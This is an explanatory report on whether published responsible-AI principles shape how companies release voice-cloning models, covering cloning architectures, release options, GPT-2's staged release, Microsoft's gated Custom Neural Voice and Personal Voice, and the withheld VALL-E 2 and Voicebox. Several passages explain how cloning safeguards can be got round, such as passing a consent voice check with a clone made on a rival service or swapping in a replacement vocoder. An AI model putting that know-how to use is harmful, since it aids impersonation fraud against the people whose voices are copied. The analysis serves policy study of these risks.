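# Responsible-AI principles and the release of generative speech models: do published principles change what companies release?

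## How voice models are released, and how to tell whether a principle made a difference

A generative speech model produces new spoken audio from text, a recording, or both. Voice cloning means using such a model to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person. Companies that build these models also publish principles stating how they will develop and deploy AI, and many of these principles include a promise to prevent misuse. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these promises change what the companies release. A company that holds back a cloning model may be following its principles, or it may be waiting for a legal opinion, a bug fix, or a better price. Telling these reasons apart requires some knowledge of how cloning works, how companies can release a model, and which rules affect their choice.

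### How a model copies a voice

Older cloning systems needed a large set of recordings for every new voice. Zero-shot cloning needs one short recording, called the reference sample, of a speaker who was not in the model's training data, and the model does not change. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described such a system at Google. Its three parts are separate neural networks, so it is easy to take apart.

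The first network, the speaker encoder, takes in the reference sample and puts out a vector, here a list of 256 numbers. The Google team trained it on 36 million utterances from 18,000 people so that two recordings of the same person would give nearly the same vector and recordings of different people would give distant ones. The second network, the synthesizer, takes the text and the speaker's vector and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. The third, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audio. A reference sample of about five seconds was enough.

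In 2018, listeners rated the likeness of cloned voices to unfamiliar speakers at 3.28 out of 5 on the cleaner of two test sets, between "moderately" and "very" similar. Cloned voices have improved a great deal since. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reports an experiment with a commercial cloning service in which listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

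Newer models merge some of the parts but keep the general order. In *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), an encoder condenses a reference sample of any length into one fixed-size vector, which the model processes before the text. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alania-2* that other models treat the reference sample as the opening of a recording and continue it. In those models, the component that converts audio into the model's internal code also serves as the speaker encoder.

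Cloning a voice requires every component of the system, so a company can limit cloning by withholding any one of them. An encoder alone can tell speakers apart but cannot produce speech. A system without its vocoder produces spectrograms but no sound. This is a weak safeguard, though, because Google's vocoder takes no speaker vector, so another one that reads the same kind of spectrogram could replace it. Withholding the speaker encoder is more selective, because the model can still produce good speech but cannot copy a stranger's voice. Jia and colleagues bypassed their encoder, fed the synthesizer random vectors, and got natural-sounding speech in the voices of ten people who do not exist. If the company instead supplies vectors for a few paid actors, users can choose among those preset voices but cannot replace them.

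The missing part makes voice cloning harder but does not rule it out. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) started from a video generator that gave users no control over who spoke. A comparatively short period of further training turned it into a cloning model whose copies scored as more similar to the target speakers than those of five dedicated systems.

### The arguments over release

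The case for caution rests on harms that have already been reported. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) collects 35 reported incidents of harm from speech generators between 2019 and 2023. Sun and colleagues cite a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller using the cloned voice of its parent company's chief executive, and the robocalls that imitated President Biden during the 2024 primaries. Other harms don't require a cloned voice. In the swatting attacks that Hutiri and colleagues describe, anonymous perpetrators use synthetic voices to report invented emergencies so that police are sent to schools or private homes. A preset voice might work well enough for this, so limiting cloning might not reduce these attacks.

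Voice cloning could also help people who have lost their voices. Jia and colleagues give this as a main reason to want cloning from a few seconds of audio, since these users cannot supply many new recordings. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) make a more general case for openness in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, which uses voice cloning as its running example. They note that open publication spreads the benefits of research and lets others check and extend it, and that restriction can leave a few groups in control of how the technology develops.

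Much of the disagreement is about whether delaying a release achieves anything. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "defector problem", in which a developer that releases while most others hold back gains an advantage, and the capability gets out anyway. They reply that slowing the spread can still help if somebody uses the time to build defences. A company that withholds a model for a year achieves very little if banks go on accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity during that time.

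### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API (an interface through which other software can call the model), downloadable, and fully open. A slightly different list is more useful for voice models, because it matters a great deal whose voice the user can generate.

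| Release option | What outsiders can do | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| No release | At most, read about the model | There is nothing to undo |
| Demo samples | Hear clips that the company chose | The clips stay in circulation, but nobody can make new ones |
| Preset voices only | Generate any text in the company's own voices | Yes, by removing a voice or closing the service |
| Gated access | Clone voices, if the company has approved the user and often the use | Yes, one customer at a time |
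| General API access | Clone voices with an ordinary account | Yes, though many customers may by then depend on it |
| Open weights | Download the model's parameters and run them privately | No |

Release options can't be ranked on a single scale because they differ in both who gets access and what the model can do. A company can sell preset voices to everyone and cloning only to approved customers, and it can expand access to either in steps. On Solaiman's gradient, a complete cloning model and a model published without its speaker encoder would both count as downloadable, though only the complete model can copy a stranger's voice.

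Whether a company can reverse a release depends on where the model runs. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a company serving a model through an API can identify its users, watch for misuse and block an account at any time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep them and run them unobserved. Removing the files from a hosting site makes them harder to get but doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded, which was also true when Microsoft partly withdrew its open VibeVoice model. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "access ratchet" because wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone. Even when a company cuts off access to an API, the audio that users have already made remains.

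Gating works poorly for downloads, because an approved user can pass the files on. Solaiman gives an example from image generation. Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

*Beyond Release* also distinguishes availability from access. A model may be free to download but unusable by anyone without the hardware. Its main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model that needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors to run locally. Hardware requirements limit access to speech models much less. Alania-2 has 488 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama, and generates speech more than six times faster than real time on a single data-centre card. Saygili and colleagues have kept its weights private, but if they had published them, hardware costs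 would have prevented almost nobody from running the model.

### GPT-2 and the idea of releasing in stages

The best-known staged release was of a text model, OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave the risk of misuse as the reason. It also quoted the company's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

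OpenAI conceded at the outset that others could reproduce the work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

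It is less clear how the staged release affected OpenAI's decisions. In August OpenAI wrote that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It also wrote that findings by its research partners or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan, but it didn't say how serious these would have to be. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI still released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). The nine months produced research that might not otherwise exist, but it is hard to say what finding would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the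 full model. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also staged a release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Safeguards on a cloning service

A company that does let customers clone voices can attach conditions. It can require a consent recording, in which the speaker reads out a statement agreeing to the cloning. Speaker verification software can then compare that recording with the reference sample to judge whether the same person is speaking in both. The company can also add an audio watermark, an inaudible signal that lets software later identify the generated audio as synthetic. It can keep a no-go voice list of prominent people whose voices it refuses to clone, and set a usage policy that lists what customers may not do.

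The company behind Alania-2, a commercial Turkish system, applies safeguards unevenly. For its closest copies, which require a minute or more of speech, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud in the browser within 15 minutes, and the voice must match the uploaded recordings. In tests, the match rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different speakers. Those rates come from only 13 people, and the pairs contained only human voices, whereas a determined fraudster would play a clone. The service refuses to synthesize the verification sentence, but it cannot prevent someone from doing so with a rival's model. For quick copies made from a few seconds of audio, the service relies only on the user's statement that the speaker has agreed. Saygili and colleagues say they have no watermark yet and no specific policy on public figures.

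Live checks, the strictest form of consent, require a person to read a sentence aloud. Unless the company makes an exception, this requirement excludes people who can no longer speak, the users whom the accessibility argument puts first.

"Consent" can mean agreement from different people. *BanglaBox* (2026), which presents a cloning model for Bangla, offers "three concrete safeguards rather than a policy disclaimer", including a watermark and written consent from everyone in its recordings. That consent does not cover other people whose voices users later copy. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) similarly distinguishes a licence to use a speech dataset from the speakers' agreement to cloning, and for that reason restricts its synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research.

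Most of these safeguards depend on the company running the model. Solaiman notes that users can more easily weaken or disable safety controls on systems they can download. An obvious candidate is a watermark that separate software adds after the model generates the speech.

### Principles, contracts and laws

Several kinds of rule can produce the same restriction, and they differ in who can enforce them. A published principle binds a company mainly through its reputation. An internal standard sets out what employees must check before a launch, and outsiders may never see it. A voluntary commitment is a pledge made to a government or jointly with other firms, which can complain if the company breaks it. A contract term binds the customer. A usage policy becomes a contract term when the customer accepts it, and the company can close the account of anyone who violates it. Licences for open weights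 can also forbid certain uses, but Solaiman observes that they are hard to enforce when nobody can monitor how a model is used. Law binds the company regardless of what it has published.

Principles also vary in how much they rule out. Ovadya and Whittlestone quote a Google statement that the company does not make research available "without first reviewing the potential risks for abuse". Google could keep this promise and still release everything it reviewed. In the 2018 cloning paper, Jia and colleagues cite Google's AI Principles as their reason for testing whether software could tell the cloned voices from real ones. It could, with an error rate of 2.86%, but they do not present the result as a condition for releasing anything.

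### A test for whether a principle changed a release

Solaiman and colleagues note that companies rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions. An outsider therefore has to work from dates, public texts and products, and can ask five questions about them.

1. Did a public text call for the restriction beforehand? It must predate the decision and be specific enough to rule something out. OpenAI's Charter came nearly a year before GPT-2, but the sentence that OpenAI quoted from it predicts less publishing in general and names no kind of model.
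2. Did the decision depart from an earlier plan? An announced launch date or an existing product provides the baseline. Without one, the restriction may be what the company was going to do anyway.
3. Did it cost the company anything? Withholding a research model that nobody meant to sell is cheap. Turning away paying customers is not.
4. Did it last once competitors released similar models? *Beyond Release* lists competitive pressure among the forces that push companies towards faster deployment and wider access. Caution that ends the month a rival launches was perhaps only affordable while there was no rival.
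5. Could law, publicity, product immaturity or revenue explain it as well? A small preview, such as the one OpenAI gave its Voice Engine, suits a cautious company, and it also suits one whose product still breaks or whose best customers are large firms.

An unfavourable answer to the fifth question can outweigh favourable answers to the other four, so the fifth deserves the most work. The test also misses principles that stopped a project before anyone outside the company heard of it, and it gives too much credit to a company that made a decision privately and then published a principle to match.

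An invented company, Halden Speech, shows how the answers combine. In January 2024 Halden publishes a principle that nobody may clone a voice through its service without evidence that the speaker agreed. In May its home state passes a law that requires a speaker's consent to cloning from January 2025. In June Halden announces that cloning will open to all customers in October, and 2,000 businesses pay deposits. In September it limits access to 50 approved customers, requires a consent recording for every clone, and refunds the other 1,950 deposits. Two rivals start selling cloning to anyone with a credit card in March 2025. Four months later Halden drops the approval process but keeps the consent recording.

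The evidence that the principle made a difference is stronger for Halden's consent recordings than for its restriction to approved customers. Both restrictions departed from the June plan, and the refunds show that Halden lost money. But the principle never mentioned approved customers, and Halden dropped the approval process soon after competitors launched. A shortage of servers would explain that restriction at least as well. The principle does cover consent, and Halden kept requiring the recordings after its rivals launched. However, when Halden changed course in September, it already knew that a law would require consent from January. The principle could explain why Halden started before then, though a careful legal department might have started early too. Halden's practice in countries without such a law would be better evidence. If it required recordings there as well, the law would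 not be enough to explain the requirement, and the main alternative explanation would be the convenience of running one product everywhere.

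## Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice: an internal review that led to gated access

Microsoft sells a voice cloning service called Custom Neural Voice through Azure, its cloud platform. A business supplies recordings of a voice actor and receives a synthetic voice that can read any text aloud. Since the service became generally available in February 2021, Microsoft has sold it only to customers it has approved, a restriction the company attributes to a review that its internal AI rules required. This is the best-documented claim that an internal rule shaped a voice product, although nearly all the documents come from Microsoft.

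### From six principles to a review

Microsoft has six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. A product manager could not tell from that list whether to sell a voice-cloning service, or to whom. In a post published a few weeks before the launch, Microsoft (2021) acknowledged that although principles are necessary, "having them alone is not enough".

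The Responsible AI Standard turns the principles into tasks for product teams. A first version took effect inside Microsoft in autumn 2019. Microsoft (2022) published a second version, and four of its requirements matter most for a synthetic voice.

| Step | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Assessment | The team describes the system's effects on people and gets approval before development starts. It updates the assessment every year, for new intended uses and before each new release stage. | Reviewers named in the compliance process of the team's own part of the company |
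| Restricted Uses | The team compares the system with a list of restricted uses and follows the rules for any match. | The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, writes the list |
| Sensitive Uses | The team answers set questions about possible harm and reports the system if it qualifies. | The Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements |
| Disclosure | The team makes sure that listeners know the audio is synthetic, and labels audio meant for use outside the system. | The team, which sets its own release criteria and tests against them |

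Microsoft credits its Sensitive Uses review with the restrictions on Custom Neural Voice. According to the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, a system qualifies for this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. Impersonation could plausibly meet any of these criteria, and Microsoft hasn't said which one applied.

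The Office of Responsible AI does not have to answer to the product team, but it is overseen by a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly and is led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The rule on Sensitive Uses requires a team to follow any requirements the review adds, but it does not specify who makes the final decision if the team objects.

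In June 2022 Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the review "led us to adopt a layered control framework". The company restricted who could buy the service, told customers in advance which uses were acceptable, and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker had taken part. According to slides by Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, Microsoft had studied synthetic voice as a "disruptive capability" and concluded that it would enable new kinds of fraud and impersonation, so the company needed policies that restricted some uses while allowing others. Horvitz lists the Sensitive Uses review as an outcome of that work.

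The dates fit this account, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of it. The service launched while the 2019 version of the Standard was in force. The 2022 version appeared 16 months after the launch, and its rules on sensitive uses and synthetic audio don't mention approving customers or recording a speaker's consent. The Standard required a review, but the reviewers chose to restrict access, and others could have followed the same rule and required only a label on the audio.

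### What a customer has to do

Microsoft calls its gated access policy Limited Access. A business fills in a registration form and picks its intended use from a list. Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses and says it will reply to the rest within 5 to 10 business days, or longer in some cases. Only "managed" customers, meaning those who already work with a Microsoft account team, are eligible, and Microsoft does not take requests to become a managed customer. Other businesses may still send in the form, in case Microsoft later finds them a place in an eligibility programme.

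The wait can be longer in practice. In May 2026 a customer wrote on Microsoft's support forum that an application for custom video avatars, also a Limited Access feature, had gone unanswered (Amrutha M, 2026, *Custom Avatar*). One moderator replied that approval typically took one to two weeks and sometimes more. Another said that only managed customers could have the feature and suggested asking the sales team about becoming one. The second moderator added that a Microsoft contact could then help to "fast track the request".

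An approved customer may use the voice only for the purpose it registered. Microsoft lists nine permitted kinds of use for Custom Neural Voice, including audiobooks, advertising, call centres and communication aids for people with speech impairments. The list allows traffic and weather announcements but not journalism.

Customers also accept Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, which covers preset voices as well as cloned ones. They must tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. They may not use it to make unsolicited phone calls, to impersonate anyone without explicit permission, or to make financial, medical or political content seem more credible. An unusually strict rule bans simulating the voice of a politician or government official, "even with their consent". iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*, a report on the 2021 launch, quotes the same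 ban, so it was already in place then.

The speaker then records a consent statement. In it, they state their name and the company that will use their voice, and acknowledge that the company will use the recordings "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". For Personal Voice, a later and faster version of the service, Microsoft has the customer upload this statement as an ordinary audio file.

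Microsoft therefore receives a file instead of hearing the speaker live, and it leaves much of the work of preventing forgery to its customers. If a customer's app lets the public clone voices, the code of conduct requires the app to make each user read a script that changes every time and to block recordings made beforehand. Users may clone only their own voices. These sensible rules resemble the live reading that the Turkish service Alania-2 carries out itself, but their value depends on how well each customer implements them.

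### How speaker verification works

VentureBeat reported at the 2021 launch that customers could start creating a synthetic voice only after the voice in the consent recording was matched to the recordings used to build it. This check stops someone from reading the consent statement themselves and then uploading recordings of another person.

Speaker verification software commonly takes the speaker encoder's vectors for the two recordings and computes their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

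*s* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + …

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the consent recording gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the voice recordings give (0.8, 0.6, 0). The score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. If the voice recordings came from a different person, with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), the score would be 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. A service that accepts scores of at least 0.70 would accept the first pair and reject the second.

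Choosing the threshold is harder than this suggests, because the scores of genuine and false pairs overlap. A speaker with a cold may score poorly against their own earlier recordings, and a brother or sister may score well. Suppose a company tests ten pairs of recordings from the same speaker and ten from different speakers, with these results:

- Same speaker: 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.72, 0.64
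- Different speakers: 0.79, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.35, 0.28, 0.20

| Lowest score accepted | Genuine speakers wrongly rejected | Other speakers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Raising the threshold catches more impostors but also rejects more honest speakers. The best setting depends partly on how common fraud is. If 1,000 people submit recordings and 10 of them are impostors, a threshold of 0.70 would let in 2 impostors and reject 99 honest speakers. A threshold of 0.80 would stop all 10 impostors but reject 297 honest speakers, which few businesses would tolerate for long. Neither the code of conduct nor the consent instructions give Microsoft's threshold or error rates, so outsiders can't tell which mistake the company is more willing to make.

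As with Alania-2, a fraudster could pass the check with a clone made on a rival's service. The clone might score 0.90 against genuine recordings of the victim, which would pass at every threshold in the table. Microsoft publishes the wording of the statement, and only the names change, so the fraudster would know what to generate. They would still need an approved account, or access to an approved customer's app with weak controls. The restriction on who can use the service is probably a stronger safeguard against this kind of fraud than the voice match.

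Microsoft's remaining safeguard is an audio watermark, which was still in development in 2021 and became part of Personal Voice in 2023. The watermark also identifies which cloned voice produced the audio. *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Bohan_Li1, 2025) reports that in Microsoft's own tests, its detector was more than 99.7% accurate on average across various kinds of audio editing. But Microsoft offers the detector only to eligible customers who request it, so a bank or newspaper that receives a suspicious recording cannot simply run the test.

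### How the gate changed from 2021 to 2026

At first, Custom Neural Voice needed so much recording that an impostor would have struggled to collect enough clean speech from a victim. AT&T's imitation of Bugs Bunny, built for a shop in Dallas, used about 2,000 phrases and lines from a voice actor. Even so, Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, a feature on the launch, explains that "general availability" meant the service was ready for production and available in more regions, but customers still had to apply.

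Personal Voice removed most of that technical barrier. *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (QinyingLiao, 2023) announced on 15 November 2023 that users could copy their own voice within seconds from a one-minute sample. Microsoft allowed only two types of use. Customers could put cloned voices in an app if they controlled what the voices said, did not let the voices read users' own text, and prevented anyone from sharing or publishing the audio. They could also use cloned voices to dub entertainment, such as films and television, if they kept sole control of the voice models and their output. Customers could write to Microsoft about other uses.

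The preview ended on 21 May 2024, when Microsoft made Personal Voice generally available, again only to approved customers. A model released in 2025 accepted samples as short as five seconds. The newer MAI-Voice models come from Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), dated 2 April, gives a maximum sample length of 120 seconds, and Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), dated 2 June, gives a range of 5 to 60 seconds. Anyone who wants to clone a voice with either model must apply through the Limited Access form and upload a consent recording.

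| | Preview, November 2023 | Later terms, July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Registered customers who met the Limited Access criteria | Registered customers who meet the Limited Access criteria, which admit only managed customers |
| Permitted uses | Apps with controlled output; entertainment dubbing | Both of these, plus business content and video translation |
| Consent recording sent to Microsoft | For every voice | For every voice except in video translation |
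| Reference sample | At least 60 seconds | 5 to 60 seconds with MAI-Voice-2 |

Microsoft has loosened the permitted uses. It now allows cloned voices in marketing, product information and internal communications, so customers can publish a lot of audio that the 2023 rule for apps would have kept inside the app. Video translation goes further and can clone every speaker in a video without Microsoft receiving an extra consent recording. The company's usage policies still require the original speaker's consent, but without a recording Microsoft cannot run the voice check described above and has to rely on the customer's word. Bohan_Li1 names two companies that use the service to translate short dramas for foreign markets. Microsoft does not give a reason for the exception, but a likely one is that collecting a statement from every actor would slow such work down.

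There is no comparable sign that eligibility has loosened. Microsoft's *What is personal voice (preview) for text to speech?*, the guide from the preview period, restricts access to "eligible customers and approved use cases", and Microsoft was still using those words in May 2026. The MAI-Voice-2 card lists many uses, from podcasts to call centres, but the list covers the whole model, including its preset voices, so it doesn't show that Microsoft has opened cloning to all those uses.

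The restrictions on Personal Voice also exclude some of the people who need fast cloning most. Someone who is losing the ability to speak may want a device that uses their own voice to say whatever they type. None of the four permitted uses covers this, and the rule for apps forbids open-ended text. Microsoft allows its professional version for communication aids, but that version needs at least 300 recorded utterances, or about half an hour of speech. A person whose speech is already failing may not be able to record that much.

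### Principle, law or sales policy

The best evidence that gated access reflects more than caution at launch is that Microsoft kept it for more than five years, while competitors such as ElevenLabs sold voice cloning to the public. Customers who wanted to clone a voice in 2026 still had to apply, even though Microsoft had thoroughly rewritten the rules that it says led to this requirement. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the rewritten Standard, which has core requirements for every system and extra ones for particular situations.

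It is harder to show that the review changed Microsoft's plans, because the company gated the service from its general launch and no public document shows what it would have done without the review. VentureBeat's article shows that the application process, the consent recording and the voice match already existed in February 2021, although *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities* (Klie, 2022) reported the June 2022 announcement as a plan to scale back. The change in 2022 was that existing customers had to register again by 30 June 2023 or lose access. This was a burden on paying customers, although Microsoft hasn't said how many it cut off.

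Limiting access to managed customers probably cost Microsoft little at first. Early users of Custom Neural Voice included AT&T, the insurer Progressive and the language-learning company Duolingo, and a business that can afford a studio and an actor is likely to have a Microsoft account manager already. The rule also saves Microsoft the expense of supporting thousands of small customers. Microsoft can defend it on safety grounds, because it knows who its managed customers are and can hold them to a contract. But the rule selects customers by their relationship with Microsoft's sales organisation, which is only loosely related to their likelihood of misusing a voice. A small audiobook publisher with excellent consent procedures would not qualify. The rule has probably cost Microsoft more sales since 2023, when cloning became quick enough for individuals and small developers to want it, but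 the company publishes no estimate.

Microsoft's handling of facial recognition gives its account some support. Crampton wrote that the company would apply similar controls to facial recognition, based on what it had learned from Custom Neural Voice. Microsoft limited its existing services to managed customers and approved uses, and withdrew features that inferred people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Removing features from an established product is a clearer sacrifice than restricting a new one, and it suggests that the review programme could impose costs on a business.

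Legal caution also explains part of the system. Both MAI-Voice cards describe the application and consent steps as ways to ensure that cloning "is conducted lawfully" and follows the company's Responsible AI policies. A firm that stores recordings of people's voices has good legal reasons to get their agreement. The ban on politicians' voices is harder to explain by legal caution, because it applies even when the politician agrees and a customer is willing to pay. Fear of an election scandal might be enough to explain it. Still, the ban is specific, dates from the launch, and gives up lawful business, so it is better evidence than the consent recording that Microsoft chose to restrain itself.

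Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's review is strict or approves almost every managed customer who applies, because there appears to be no public count of rejected applications for Custom Neural Voice or Personal Voice. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft counts more than 1,900 submissions to the Sensitive Uses programme since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Its account of those reviews doesn't state how many ended in refusal or how many concerned speech. The case studies cover products such as image generators, a health assistant and office agents, but no voice model.

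Microsoft publicises some refusals. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras. For Custom Neural Voice, the article lists only controls and gives no example of a customer Microsoft turned away.

The nearest thing to an outside check is certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Microsoft holds it for products including Foundry, its platform for AI developers. The auditor confirms that the company has a process and follows it, but does not decide whether a particular customer should have been allowed to clone a voice. Having a process also does not guarantee a restrictive result. The review rules in Microsoft's own Standard apply to all its AI systems, but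 the company withheld one research model, VALL-E 2, and let anyone download another, VibeVoice.

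## VALL-E 2 and Voicebox: research models announced but withheld

VALL-E 2 belongs to a series of voice-cloning models that Microsoft's researchers have described in detail since January 2023 without letting the public use them. Meta similarly announced Voicebox in June 2023 but did not release it. Both companies published enough for a skilled team to build its own version. Neither model was on sale, so these cases are harder to interpret than Custom Neural Voice, a product Microsoft could refuse to sell to particular customers.

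### How VALL-E copies a voice

The first VALL-E, described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), needs three seconds of speech to imitate a voice. It handles sound much as a language model handles text. An audio codec, which is software that compresses sound, divides the recording into 75 frames per second and describes each frame with eight codes, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes. One network takes these codes and the text, then predicts the first code of each new frame in sequence. A second network fills in the other seven codes, and the codec converts the predicted codes into audio.

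In VALL-E 2, the codec also serves as the speaker encoder. Microsoft used EnCodec, which Meta had already open-sourced, so keeping the codec private would not have prevented cloning. Publishing the model's two networks would have given the public a complete cloning system.

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of public audiobook recordings. On one test set, listeners rated how closely its cloned voices resembled the original speakers at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for YourTTS, a strong system that anyone could download. VALL-E was therefore clearly better at cloning voices than what the public already had, but it skipped or repeated words and copied accented speakers less well.

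*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fixed much of the original VALL-E's instability. The original model was unstable because it chose each code at random according to its probability, but restricting it to the most likely codes could trap it in an endless loop. VALL-E 2 first chooses from the most likely codes. If its choice already fills more than a tenth of the last few positions, it draws again from the full range. It can also predict codes in groups, which makes it faster.

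### What "human parity" meant

Chen and colleagues call VALL-E 2 the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity". They define this as beating real recordings on three measures: how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong, how natural the speech sounds, and how closely it resembles the speaker. They limit the claim to LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and VCTK, a collection of sentences read aloud by people with many different accents.

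Twenty native speakers of American English rated the speech, with one test sentence for each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers. The table shows the better score from two versions of the model in each test. Naturalness scores run from −3 to 3, where 0 means the clone sounded as natural as the real recording.

| Test | Likeness, real recording | Likeness, VALL-E 2 | Naturalness, VALL-E 2 |
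|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.13 | 4.61 | +0.03 |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 4.47 | 4.47 | +0.16 |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 4.53 | 4.28 | +0.08 |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 4.74 | 4.26 | +0.11 |

A clone can score higher than a real recording because the model copies one particular sample, while people don't sound exactly the same each time they speak. The claim holds on LibriSpeech, although the lead in naturalness is tiny. On VCTK, no version beats real recordings on all three measures. The best likeness score ties with real recordings, and it falls behind them when the listener has a longer sample to compare.

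Speaker verification software also scored the clones lower than real speech. On LibriSpeech, two real recordings of the same person averaged 0.779 for similarity, while a real recording and a clone averaged 0.643. A bank's voice check might still accept the clone, depending on the bank's threshold. "Human parity" fairly describes the results for short, clean sentences read aloud, but the tests did not cover a telephone conversation with someone who knows the speaker.

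### What Microsoft withheld, and what it was already selling

Microsoft published papers and audio samples for both models but no code or weights. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, the project page for VALL-E 2, describes the model as "purely a research project" and says the company has no current plans to put it in a product or widen public access. The accompanying ethics statement names the risks of fooling voice identification and impersonating a specific person.

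The statement sets two conditions for real-world use: a procedure for confirming that speakers have agreed to the cloning, and a model that detects synthetic speech. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues set neither condition and wrote only that a detector was possible. Chen and colleagues repeated this without presenting a detector. Both teams promised to follow Microsoft's AI Principles "when further developing the models", but neither gave the principles as a reason for withholding the current model.

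Chen and colleagues say they ran the experiments on the assumption that the user had agreed to be the target speaker. The LibriSpeech voices come from LibriVox, a public audiobook project whose readers have not necessarily agreed to have their voices cloned.

When the VALL-E 2 paper appeared in June 2024, Microsoft was already selling a similar product, Personal Voice. Its consent recording and watermark came close to meeting both conditions in the paper's ethics statement. Microsoft was evidently willing to sell zero-shot voice cloning under controls.

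It is unclear whether Personal Voice and the VALL-E models share any technology. The VALL-E papers and project pages don't mention Personal Voice. In *How do we gain access to VALL-E?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Barton (2023) asked which subscription to buy. A moderator replied that the project had no waiting list and suggested Custom Neural Voice instead, but didn't say whether the two were related. If Personal Voice used a model closely related to VALL-E, Microsoft withheld the research version while selling access to much the same capability. If it didn't, the product team may simply have had no use for VALL-E 2.

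### Voicebox and the classifier offered with it

In *Introducing Voicebox*, published on its research site on 16 June 2023, Meta said it was not releasing the model or code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It shared audio samples and a paper instead.

Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained Voicebox to reconstruct a hidden part of a recording from the transcript and the surrounding sound. To clone a voice, a user supplies a reference sample, and the model generates the new sentence as if it were a missing part of the recording that follows the sample. Two seconds of speech are enough, and the model works in six languages. In English, a speech recogniser wrongly transcribed 1.9% of the words in Voicebox's output, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E, and Voicebox's clones also scored as more similar to the original speakers.

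Instead of releasing Voicebox, Meta described a classifier that distinguishes the model's output from real speech. Meta called the classifier "highly effective", and it made no mistakes in the first test. But Le and colleagues explain that this test was easy, because the classifier was probably detecting traces left by Voicebox's vocoder.

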